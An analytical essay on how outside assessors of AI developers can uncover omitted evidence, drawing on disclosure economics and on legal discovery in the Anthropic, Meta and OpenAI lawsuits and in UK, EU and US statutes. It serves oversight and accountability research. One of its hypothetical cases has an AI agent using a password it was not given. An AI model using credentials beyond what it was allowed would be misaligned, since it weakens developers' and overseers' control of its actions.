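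Assessors can learn more by reviewing work that a developer chooses to share than by repeating it themselves. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone would be able to download and alter, OpenAI trained them to be as harmful as possible to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside groups have the computing resources and skills to do this, so OpenAI gave assessors its methods and results and asked for criticism. It changed the experiment on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

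Confirmation can also reveal some problems when the evidence is incomplete. In case (b), the assessor doesn't know that the model failed a first version of the hacking test, but can still check whether the repaired test measures hacking ability properly. If the engineer repaired it by removing the hardest part of the attack, a competent reviewer may notice. The assessor would still not know if an engineer had run a sound test five times and reported only the lowest score.

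The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a system should work and may not match how it does work. It also notes that a review of methods can't catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. It advises reviewers to look out for developers who select supportive data or treat an absence of evidence as proof of safety. But reviewers can recognise selective use of data only if they have some idea of what the developer left out.

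The principle that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary is more doubtful. It works for a narrow task such as rerunning a known test. But when the purpose is to find omissions, nobody can tell in advance what is necessary, and the developer has to decide for the assessor.

### Four premises and five cases

The general case for curated disclosure is that it takes few resources, protects secrets, uses what the developer knows about its own records, and makes lying risky. All four premises are partly true, but they hold up much better in some of the five cases than in others.

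Curated disclosure takes little work when people hand over what they already have. METR's review of the pilot report took about ten weeks, and a small team conducted much of it through a shared chat channel. Listing the seventh model in case (a), or adding the first score in case (b), would take an employee a few minutes. But to find the incident in case (c), the developer would need to search its chat channels or question its engineers, and to find the concern in case (d), it would have to ask everyone who works on monitoring. Doing all this thoroughly would take a good part of the work of an outside search. In case (e), the developer could easily describe its 30-day deletion rule, but it could not recover the log.

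A developer's need to protect secrets is a better reason to restrict who sees the evidence than to let the developer choose what evidence they see. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Anthropic shared the unredacted version of its report with METR.

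Secrecy and completeness conflict most over the missing model. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that it intends to release or that are ready for use in products, and gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it. An experimental model could easily fall outside that default, and an assessor who has never heard of it can't argue that the evaluation needs it. The developer could disclose that the model exists and what staff use it for without revealing its design. In case (b), the two scores would be of little use to a competitor, and in case (c), the developer could describe the incident without giving the password. Secrecy hardly matters in cases (d) and (e), where there is no document left to protect.

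Developers know things that assessors need. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that, in tests of hacking ability, GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks when the software around it preserved the important parts of earlier work as the record grew. An assessor who left out this feature would underestimate the model, so OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance. Similarly, the engineer in case (b) can explain the fault in the hacking test better than any outsider.

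A developer is made up of thousands of people. In cases (a), (c) and (d), the person who fills in the questionnaire may know none of the relevant facts, and in case (e) nobody does. Assessors should therefore ask for a short account of how the developer arrived at each important answer, including which teams it consulted and which systems it searched. If the list of models came from the product department alone, the assessor would know to ask the research department.

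Liability works best against deliberate lies about specific facts. A manager who is hiding the seventh model may be reluctant to sign a statement that there are only six, particularly if computing records could later prove it false. Liability does little in case (b) if the engineer only has to confirm that the assessor has all relevant results, because the engineer honestly thinks the first run was irrelevant. It would be better to ask for confirmation that the assessor has the score from every run, including runs that staff considered faulty. The engineer could not truthfully sign that without disclosing the first score.

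In case (c), the manager who believes the incident log is complete can sign truthfully to the best of his knowledge. A duty like the one in section 418 might make him ask the engineers first, though it is unclear how many people a reasonable manager would ask. In case (d), the engineer keeps her doubts to herself unless someone asks her. Fear of liability could even make answers less useful if lawyers reduce them to the narrowest wording that is safe to sign.

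For the deleted April log, the most valuable statement the developer could make is that records are missing. If the assessor asks which records from the period no longer exist, the developer can truthfully reply that it has erased all agent logs more than 30 days old. The assessor still won't learn what the April log contained, but it can ask the developer to stop deleting logs and can avoid concluding that nothing happened that month.

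## What an assessor can infer from silence

If a developer doesn't answer a question, or leaves a result out of the material it supplies, the assessor has to decide what to infer from the silence. Economists took up this problem around 1980, mostly by studying sellers who know more than buyers about their goods. Their early results showed that, under certain conditions, a seller will reveal even unflattering facts, because buyers assume the worst about anything it leaves out. If AI developers met those conditions, assessors would hardly need a right to demand documents, because a ban on lying would be enough.

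An adverse inference is the conclusion that missing evidence would have been unfavourable to the party that failed to produce it. Courts sometimes impose this conclusion as a penalty for losing evidence, but an assessor can also reach it by ordinary reasoning. Its strength then depends on why the evidence might be missing.

### The box of apples

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The merchant may say nothing about the number in a box, or make a vague statement, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If he says "There are at least six," the buyer reasons that a merchant with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so there must be exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a merchant who says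 nothing is selling an empty box. Since buyers will think this way, the merchant does best to state the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Golding (1982) describes it in rounds in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, and the same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose a test would give each developer a safety score, with scores spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If every developer kept quiet, an assessor would assume each had the average score, 0.5. Developers above 0.5 would therefore publish their scores. The rest would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 would have nothing to gain by publishing.

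Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but misreport none. For an AI developer, the argument needs six premises:

1. The developer can't lie, because someone can verify whatever it discloses.
2. Disclosure costs it nothing.
3. It wants the assessor to think as well of it as possible, and both agree on which results are good.
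4. The assessor knows that the developer has the evidence.
5. The assessor draws the sceptical conclusion, and the developer expects this.
6. Any small change in the assessor's estimate matters to the developer.

The first premise holds for a test score that the assessor can reproduce. It is much less realistic for a claim that staff have never seen a model cheat, because nobody can fully prove that claim. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) reports that several papers have shown that unravelling can fail when information is only partly verifiable.

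The sixth premise fails if the assessor gives only a few grades. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines this problem for buyers and policymakers who choose among a few options. Suppose an assessor passes any developer whose expected score is at least 0.4. If all developers stay silent, the assessor expects 0.5 from each and passes them all. A developer with a score of 0.1 therefore passes by staying silent, and one with 0.9 has no reason to disclose its evidence because it passes anyway. An assessor who wants developers to volunteer evidence should not rely on a single pass mark.

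Milgrom openly acknowledged the fourth premise, pointing out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Managers sign much the same statement in a written representation, but auditors don't treat it as proof. Milgrom suggested studying a case where the number of facts the salesman has is uncertain, but did not do so himself.

### When the evidence may not exist

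Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, published the best-known model of this situation in 1985. In the model, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is ignorant or is hiding bad news, so managers disclose only some of what they know. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the idea further.

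A simple case shows how much a developer can hide. Suppose the evidence would show a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer has the evidence with probability p, whatever the score, and wants the assessor's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. If it has no evidence, it can only stay silent. If the assessor's estimate is t when the developer is silent, a developer with evidence will disclose a score above t and hide one below it.

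The assessor knows this, and can work out t by considering who stays silent. A share 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their average score is 1/2. Another share, p × t, have evidence of a score below t, and their average is t/2. The assessor's estimate should equal the average for all silent developers:

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + (p × t) × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is t = q/(1 + q), where q is the square root of 1 − p. Golding found the same threshold in 1982 for firms whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive.

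The share of developers that stay silent, (1 − p) + pt, also equals q. Of these developers, a share 1 − q are hiding something.

| Chance that the developer has the evidence (p) | It hides scores below (t) | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

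When p is 0.5, an assessor who accuses a silent developer of concealment will be wrong about seven times in ten. When p is 0.99, the accusation will usually be right, but the 1% doubt about whether the evidence exists still lets developers hide the worst 9% of scores. This is a serious weakness in safety work, where the worst results matter most.

The assessor's estimate is correct on average, but it can be badly wrong about a particular developer. With p at 0.9, the assessor estimates 0.24 for every silent developer. That is too high for a developer hiding a score of 0.02, and too low for one that has no evidence and would probably have scored around 0.5.

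In a large company, p also has to be the chance that the person answering the assessor has the evidence. In case (c), the engineers know about the misused password, but the manager who supplies the incident log doesn't, so his silence gives the assessor little reason to suspect anything. And if the assessor has never thought of a particular kind of evidence, it won't notice the developer's silence about it.

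### Finding out that a test was run

In case (b), the dropped result, the assessor doesn't know about the first run of the hacking test. Suppose the assessor puts the chance of an earlier run, p, at 0.5. In the simple model, the developer can then hide any score below a threshold, t, of 0.41. If the assessor finds a record of the earlier run in the testing system, p becomes 1 and t falls to 0. The developer then does best to hand over any score above the lowest possible, because the assessor will assume that a withheld score is the lowest.

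Knowing that a test was run can therefore be as useful to an assessor as a right to see the result. Even without the power to compel disclosure, the assessor can tell the developer, "We know about the run on 4 March, and without the score we will assume that the model was dangerous." This works only if the developer cares about the assessor's conclusion and believes that the assessor will carry out the threat. An assessor that depends on the developer's goodwill may find it hard to make the threat credible.

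Records of test runs can also protect an honest developer, which gives it a selfish reason to keep them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails in Dye's model and others like it because the sender can't prove that it lacks evidence. A developer with a reliable log of every test run could prove that it never ran a particular test, so it would not be suspected along with developers that are hiding bad scores.

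A right to see the result is still better in some cases than inferring it from silence. If the developer refuses to explain a known run, the assessor may infer that the result was bad, but won't learn what the model did or how to prevent it.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people reason as the theory requires. In their experiment, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. The sender couldn't lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Both knew that the sender had the number, so the fourth premise held. If disclosure had unravelled completely, receivers would have guessed 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

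Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see, so their guesses were too high. Suppose that senders hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest. If 1s and 2s are equally common, the hidden numbers average 1.5. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it and has no reason to change.

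Jin and colleagues asked players what they expected others to do, and found that senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous. Receivers erred partly because they underestimated how bad the hidden numbers were.

When receivers learned the true number after each round, they could see how low the hidden numbers tended to be, and their guesses became more sceptical. Jin and colleagues attribute the excess trust specifically to receivers who lacked such feedback.

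When an AI developer leaves a question unanswered, assessors rarely learn what the answer would have been. They could keep a list of unanswered questions and return to it when a lawsuit, a leak or better access reveals the facts. An assessor who found that silence had concealed bad news in seven of ten cases would know to be more suspicious next time.

A professional who spends months on an assessment may well be warier than someone guessing numbers in a laboratory. The assessor's readers are probably more like the receivers in those experiments. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concluded from such experiments that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. AI assessors could help their readers in the same way by listing the questions that a developer declined to answer. Readers can't be sceptical of a silence they don't know about, and METR's pilot allowed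 companies to leave unannounced.

### Evidence that is costly to reveal

A developer can have legitimate reasons to withhold even favourable evidence, such as a full account of good security. Smith sets out the standard model of this problem in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Let c be the developer's loss from disclosing, measured on the same scale as the score. The developer then discloses only if its score exceeds the assessor's estimate for silent developers by at least c.

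With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, silent developers average half the threshold, so the threshold is 2c. If c is 0.1, developers hide scores below 0.2, so an assessor can infer a lot from silence. If c is 0.3, they hide scores below 0.6, and many silent developers have respectable scores. Once c reaches 0.5, nobody discloses and the assessor learns nothing from silence. This holds even though the assessor knows that every developer has the evidence.

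*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) emphasises, however, that costs prevent unravelling only if they are large enough to offset the benefits of disclosure. When a developer says that a document is sensitive, the assessor should therefore ask how much harm it would do to show it to this particular reader. Publishing a security plan could be disastrous, while showing it to two people bound to secrecy may do very little harm, so silence towards a trusted assessor is much more suspicious than silence towards the public.

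### Scoring a silent developer

Organisations that publish safety scores for AI companies have to decide how to score a company that discloses nothing. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes this as a choice between incentive compatibility and calibration. The scorer can mark the company down for its silence, which gives the company a reason to disclose, or can give its best estimate of how safe the company is.

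The case for a penalty for silence is that scoring a silent company by best estimate rewards concealment. A company that knows its security is worse than people think does better to say nothing. The case against is that readers can't take a penalised score at face value. The company can then dismiss the scorer as ignorant, which Shlegeris thinks would work especially well on its own employees and others with private information.

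AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a low score for security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that this made the ratings less credible or usable. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they may also have known of good security measures that weren't public.

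The simple model suggests that the two sides are closer than they seem. Suppose again that p is 0.9 and disclosure is free. A scorer who gives every silent company the overall average of 0.5 will score them too high on average, because companies with evidence of scores below 0.5 will all keep quiet. The true average among silent companies would be about 0.30. A best estimate allows for this concealment and comes to 0.24 once companies have adjusted to being scored this way, so a calibrated score already includes a substantial penalty for silence.

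The dispute is about whether to go further and give silent companies a 0. If companies believe the threat, all those with evidence will disclose it, which is a big improvement. But then only companies with no evidence will stay silent, and their true average is 0.5. The penalty works by making the published score wrong for these companies. Some of them could avoid the 0 by running the test, and a scorer may reasonably want to push them to do so, but it should not present the 0 as an estimate of their safety.

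Google's security is a different case because Google clearly knows how it protects its models. Smith suggests that when managers are known to have information, the harm from disclosing it is the more likely explanation for their silence. Disclosing security details would do a lot of harm, so the website had weaker grounds for a low score than if Google had withheld, say, a test result that was safe to publish. An assessor would have had stronger grounds if Google had refused its offer to read the security plan in confidence.

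Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. An assessor can reasonably be less suspicious of silence from a company that has disclosed bad news in the past. But Golding warns that a firm with a good reputation may sometimes be tempted to exploit it by passing off a bad product as one of unknown quality.

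Shlegeris thinks scorers should plausibly try assuming the worst, although he expects it to be hard to persuade people to accept the results. It would be safer to publish two scores, one for how safe the company probably is and another for how much it has disclosed. A company could then have a respectable safety score with a wide margin of error and a disclosure score of zero. This gives it a reason to disclose more without asking readers to believe something the scorer doesn't. But newspapers and customers may look only at the safety score.

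### Tests that nobody runs

A developer might prefer not to test at all if a bad result will count against it. Golding's model shows how being able to hide bad results encourages firms to test. Suppose testing is free, no other firm tests, and buyers assume that an untested product has the average score of 0.5. A firm that tests can publish a score above 0.5 and hide one below it. Half the time it publishes a score, which averages 0.75, and otherwise buyers still assume 0.5, so its expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

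An assessor who can see every test run takes away this advantage. A developer that tests must now accept whatever score it gets, which averages 0.5, the same as it would have had without testing. Any cost or fear of embarrassment is then enough to deter it from testing. Golding also mentions that legal liability could discourage firms from finding out about their products. So an assessor who carelessly uses the records that expose dropped results could lead developers to run fewer tests.

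An assessor can stop treating an untested AI model as average by publishing a list of the tests it expects from any competent developer and counting a missing test as an omission. This becomes easier as more developers run the tests. In Golding's model, when every other firm tests, buyers assume that an untested product is the worst possible.

Governments could also make some tests compulsory. Golding found that this can help or harm. In his worked example, compulsory testing gave firms a reason to improve their products and left society better off, but a slightly higher cost of testing would have reversed the result. The case for compulsory testing is probably stronger for dangerous AI models. In the simplest version of Golding's model, a test only shifts money between better and worse sellers, whereas a test that reveals a dangerous ability in an AI model can lead the developer to add safeguards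 before anyone is hurt.

### Facts buried in a mass of documents

A developer can also disclose a damaging fact where no one is likely to read it. If it hands over 200,000 pages and reports a failed test on page 140,000, the assessor cannot infer anything from silence, because the developer did disclose the failure.

Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of N facts. He shows that in one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose that a developer has run 200 tests and the assessor has time to review only 20. If the developer chooses which 20, the assessor should expect to see the best ones. If the lowest of their scores is 0.9, the other 180 scores could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so the assessor has learned very little about the worst results.

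The assessor would do better to choose the 20 itself, at random or by looking for the tests most likely to reveal danger. It could also ask the developer to name the documents most damaging to its safety case. If the developer names trivial ones and the assessor later finds the failed test on page 140,000, the assessor can treat the omission much as it would treat silence about a test known to exist.

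## The right to demand documents

If an assessor only has permission to ask a developer to name its most damaging documents, the developer can ignore the request. A discovery right removes that choice by giving the assessor an enforceable power to obtain evidence that the developer has not offered.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's permission. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers would presumably have needed OpenAI's consent to pursue any further questions.

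Rights to demand documents vary greatly in strength. An assessor who can decide what is relevant has a stronger right than one who must accept the developer's judgment or persuade a court. Some rights require the developer to hand over a document unless it wins an exemption, while others let it keep the document until someone orders its release. Rights also differ in who pays for the search. A developer that refuses may face a fine, a criminal charge, a damaging statement in a published report, or no penalty at all.

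Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant assessors' requests by default. This favours the assessor, but a developer can refuse if it explains why, so the assessor still depends on the developer's permission. A contract could turn that permission into a right, but only for as long as the developer keeps renewing the contract.

### Describing something you have not seen

Assessors have to describe the evidence they request without having seen it, so they can ask for only the part of the relevant evidence they know enough about. A power to compel answers helps them obtain that part, but does not by itself increase how much they know to ask for.

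Lawyers avoid this problem by describing a kind of document instead of a particular one. An assessor who has never heard of the seventh model in case (a) can still demand records of every model that any employee ran last month, which covers the seventh. Such a demand relies on a property that the unknown item probably shares with known ones, such as its date, the system that stores it or the amount of computing it used.

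The drawback is that the assessor can't easily tell whether the answer is complete. If it asks about every model in use and the developer reports six, the answer alone doesn't show whether there is a seventh. The assessor depends on somebody at the developer to decide what the request covers, search for it and report the result honestly.

### Discovery in American courts

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can obtain evidence from the other before trial through a process called discovery. The federal rules combine several ways to obtain documents that the requester can describe only roughly. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints these rules in full.

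Rule 26 requires each side, without waiting for a request, to name the people and supply or describe the documents that it may use to support its own case. This duty does not cover a document that would only hurt the company. The *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1991) would have required each side to name everyone likely to have information that bears significantly on any claim or defence. The present rule is close to curated disclosure, though it gives the other side some names and places to start from.

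A party can then demand anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. To judge proportionality, courts weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. EDRM's guide *Rule 26* sets out the December 2015 amendments that gave this test its current form. Access to information should count in favour of people suing an AI developer, because the developer holds nearly all of it. But the test is vague. Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015) notes that the rule-makers received more than 2,000 comments, including complaints that some factors were ambiguous.

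Rule 34 covers requests for documents and data. The requester must describe each item or category with "reasonable particularity", and the company normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection, so someone looking for omissions can learn that withheld material exists. The company must also produce documents as it ordinarily keeps them or label them to match the request, which makes it somewhat harder to hide a failed test among thousands of pages.

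Rule 30(b)(6) addresses the problem that any one employee can truthfully answer "I don't know." The requester lists subjects, and the company must choose one or more people to testify under oath about what the company knows or can reasonably find out. In case (c), if the manager who supplies the incident log had heard of no misused passwords, he would have to make enquiries before testifying, or the company would have to send someone better informed. The requester can list "how staff respond when an agent uses a password it was not given" as a subject without knowing of any incident.

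A lawyer must sign every disclosure and response after a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer certifies that initial disclosures are complete and correct, but certifies only that a response to a request follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. If the requester asks for an order to compel an answer, the judge must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. A company that later learns its response was materially incomplete must correct it.

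If a company refuses a request, the requester must try to settle the matter before going to the judge, and whoever loses the argument usually pays the other side's costs. If the judge orders the company to comply and it disobeys, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved against it or decide the whole case for the other side. The company normally pays for its own searches, although a judge can divide the expense differently.

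The ability to make further requests is the most useful feature of this right for finding unknown evidence. An early document may name a person, project or system, and the requester can then demand that person's messages or that system's records. Each find makes K a little larger.

### What authors and publishers found at Anthropic

According to the law firm McKool Smith, the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using books without permission to build its AI products. Ten months later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) described in detail how the company had obtained many of the books. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen).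 In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the site Pirate Library Mirror.

The court's *Order on Class Certification* quotes messages between staff. When a founder saw that the Pirate Library Mirror was ready to download, he wrote "just in time!" to colleagues, and one answered "zlibrary my beloved". The exhibit's page number, 0391318, suggests that Anthropic had handed over several hundred thousand pages. No outsider could have asked for this exchange specifically, but a request for messages about acquiring books would cover it. An assessor would likewise need to request documents by topic to find the incident in case (c).

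The plaintiffs had to seek a court order for other records. *Plaintiffs' Letter Motion to Compel* (2025), filed in July, asked the judge to order Anthropic to search for board minutes on three topics, basic financial statements, and its founders' communications about whether to set it up as a for-profit company. These are ordinary corporate records, and the plaintiffs were still asking for them after 11 months, with the end of discovery approaching.

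The plaintiffs also sought evidence from outside Anthropic. In June their *Motion to Compel Production of Anthropic Founder Records* (2025) alleged that Mann and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had led the pirating of LibGen books at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. It asked the judge to make OpenAI produce documents and the transcript of testimony that Mann had given that March. The power to demand documents from third parties is valuable because the company under examination can't edit their copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

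A group of music publishers was also suing Anthropic in the same court, over song lyrics. The publishers learned from the Bartz case that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download usually upload too. They argued in a *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding Anthropic's Torrenting* (2025) that records of this were relevant to their existing claims and a new one. The judge handling the dispute put off ruling on most of it in the *Order Granting in Part and Deferring in Part Discovery Dispute* (2025). But she made Anthropic give the publishers unredacted briefs from the Bartz case, according to *Concord Music tries to use Bartz book author tactic to get discovery* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

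*No Bartz II* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that another judge refused to let the publishers add the new claim, partly because they had not reasonably investigated it and partly because discovery was about to close. Anthropic then succeeded in barring deposition questions about torrenting. The publishers had the same legal powers over Anthropic as the other group, but only the other group had asked the right questions in time.

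### Following leads at Meta and OpenAI

The writers who sued Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a case that began in July 2023, used Meta's publications to find evidence. Their request number 118 covered all documents about Meta's efforts to stop its Llama models from reproducing copyrighted material. The court's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* describes how they then sought data mentioned in particular sections of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers. An assessor can likewise use a developer's technical reports as a partial list of what the developer has not published.

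The authors also used early documents to identify more people whose messages they wanted. In a later order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered their request for the work emails and chat messages of four more Meta employees. The authors said documents they already had showed that these four were integral to downloading from LibGen and another pirate library, Anna's Archive.

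The same order deals with a dispute over cloud records. Meta had produced Amazon Web Services invoices and data transfer logs for April to October 2024, the period in which it said it had used the service for torrenting. The authors considered this insufficient. Even with a cloud provider's bills, an assessor can't detect a download in March if the company supplies only the bills from April onwards.

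The authors also wanted a designated witness on "seeding", the uploading of files to other users. They got one only after asking the district judge to overrule the magistrate judge who handled discovery. Almost three years after the case began, in an *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*, the district judge let them add a claim based on uploading but refused them class discovery. He called the decision "quite difficult" because they had already filed four versions of their complaint.

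The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In that case and others in New York, a major dispute was how many of users' ChatGPT conversations OpenAI had to hand over. Citing users' privacy, OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld her order in January 2026. The whole sample is more useful to anyone looking for evidence they didn't anticipate, because OpenAI's search could have found only conversations that matched its search terms.

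OpenAI has also used discovery against authors. In one case it demanded documents from their literary agents, assistants and production companies, and the authors replied that they had already searched diligently. Even when a judge can intervene, each side can argue for months about how thoroughly the other has searched.

### Powers that do not need a lawsuit

A statute can give outsiders a right to information without making them sue, as British law has long done for company auditors. Under section 499 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor can see the company's books, accounts and vouchers at all times, and can require any officer or employee to provide whatever information or explanations the auditor thinks necessary for its duties. The auditor doesn't have to describe a document before asking for an explanation. Section 500 extends the power to overseas subsidiaries by making the parent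 company take all reasonable steps to obtain what the auditor asks for.

Section 501 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give the auditor information that is materially misleading, false or deceptive, punishable by up to two years in prison. Failing to answer without delay is a lesser offence, unless answering was not reasonably practicable. If the auditor can't obtain everything it needs, section 498 requires it to say so in its report. The right covers only what an auditor needs to examine the accounts, which would rarely include an AI agent's logs. The act also protects privileged communications.

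Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that the law requires for general-purpose AI models, along with any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and specify the information required, so the Commission has to describe information it hasn't seen. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself when that information is insufficient or when investigating serious risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

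A provider that refuses, or that intentionally or negligently gives an incomplete answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Penalising negligence is sensible, because many omissions come from a poor search rather than a lie. But an outside assessor can't use these powers unless the Commission appoints it.

Illinois gives the right to demand documents to an auditor that the developer hires. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the act. Latham & Watkins'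 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the final law kept this access.

The clause does not name anyone to decide what is reasonably necessary, and it mentions materials but not staff or computer systems. The engrossed bill penalises a developer that fails to have an audit, by up to $1 million for a first violation, but does not list refusal of access as a violation. The state's attorney general could still argue that an audit done without the necessary materials is not the audit the law requires. The auditor can't sue, since the bill creates no private right of action. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

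The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, would go further. It would give annual auditors timely access to materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary. The largest developers would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier, which would have similar access "upon request". The verifier would have to describe any material limitation on its access in its report, and could refer violations to the attorney general. A developer that denied access would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the verifier's access as available "at any time", which is stronger than the bill's wording.

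The bill would also require the verifier's lead assessor to certify that the report omits no material information. An assessor can honestly certify this only for information they know about. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that members introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that the House referred it to two committees.

| Power | Who can use it | Who first decides what is needed | What can follow a refusal |
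|---|---|---|---|
| US civil discovery | A party to a lawsuit | The company, subject to a judge | A court order and costs; for disobedience, loss of the case |
| UK Companies Act 2006 | The company's auditor | The auditor | A criminal offence and a disclosure in the audit report |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer | Unclear | No listed penalty for refusing access |
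| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An annual auditor; a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Unclear | Up to $1 million a day; the verifier must report limits on its access |

The British model gives the examiner the most discretion, while the federal bill covers the most kinds of evidence. A good law for AI assessors would combine the British auditor's power to decide what is necessary with the federal bill's access to staff and systems. It should also require every assessor to report refusals publicly, because the threat of publication takes no effort to enforce.

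### Cost, fishing and delay

Developers can reasonably object that searches cost money and take up skilled staff's time. The evidence from ordinary lawsuits is fairly reassuring. Committee notes in the US Code (2011) cite the Columbia Survey, which found that discovery costs were generally not oppressive and that discovery often produced evidence the parties could not otherwise have obtained. But that survey dates from the 1960s, when companies had far fewer records to search. A better reply today is that these laws exempt small companies. Illinois requires audits only of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the proposed federal verifiers would examine only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

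Companies often call a broad demand a "fishing expedition". In a lawsuit, a judge can compare the demand with the claims and reject any irrelevant parts. An assessor looking for omissions has no claim to compare it with and has to search without knowing what is there. The demand can still be limited to certain subjects and dates. For example, it could cover six months of records about how agents use passwords, and exclude salaries, customer contracts and the design of future models. If those records give the assessor reason to look elsewhere, the assessor can explain why and make a further demand.

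People who object to document demands often fear that secrets will be exposed. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice warns that the auditing rules in an earlier federal draft could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Courts deal with this by letting the other side read material that the public can't. Months after the settlement in the Bartz case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California was still deciding what the public could see, in its *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026).

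The Illinois law lets developers keep documents on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions protect secrets, but they could make it very hard to match 15 training runs to 12 models. An assessor needs to take away at least a list of what it has compared.

A developer may offer assessors extra data or computing power in place of the evidence it wants to protect. Goyal and colleagues tested such exchanges in simulated audits. Extra data and computing power mattered more than access to a model's inner workings for measuring bias in small models, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response. Such exchanges may therefore work well only when the developer is honest.

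The most serious objection to relying on document demands for AI is that they are slow. The writers suing Anthropic took ten months to get the main facts into a court order, and the case against Meta was still changing after almost three years. A developer may replace its best model several times in that period. Even 30 days to answer a request is a long time if staff are already using the model.

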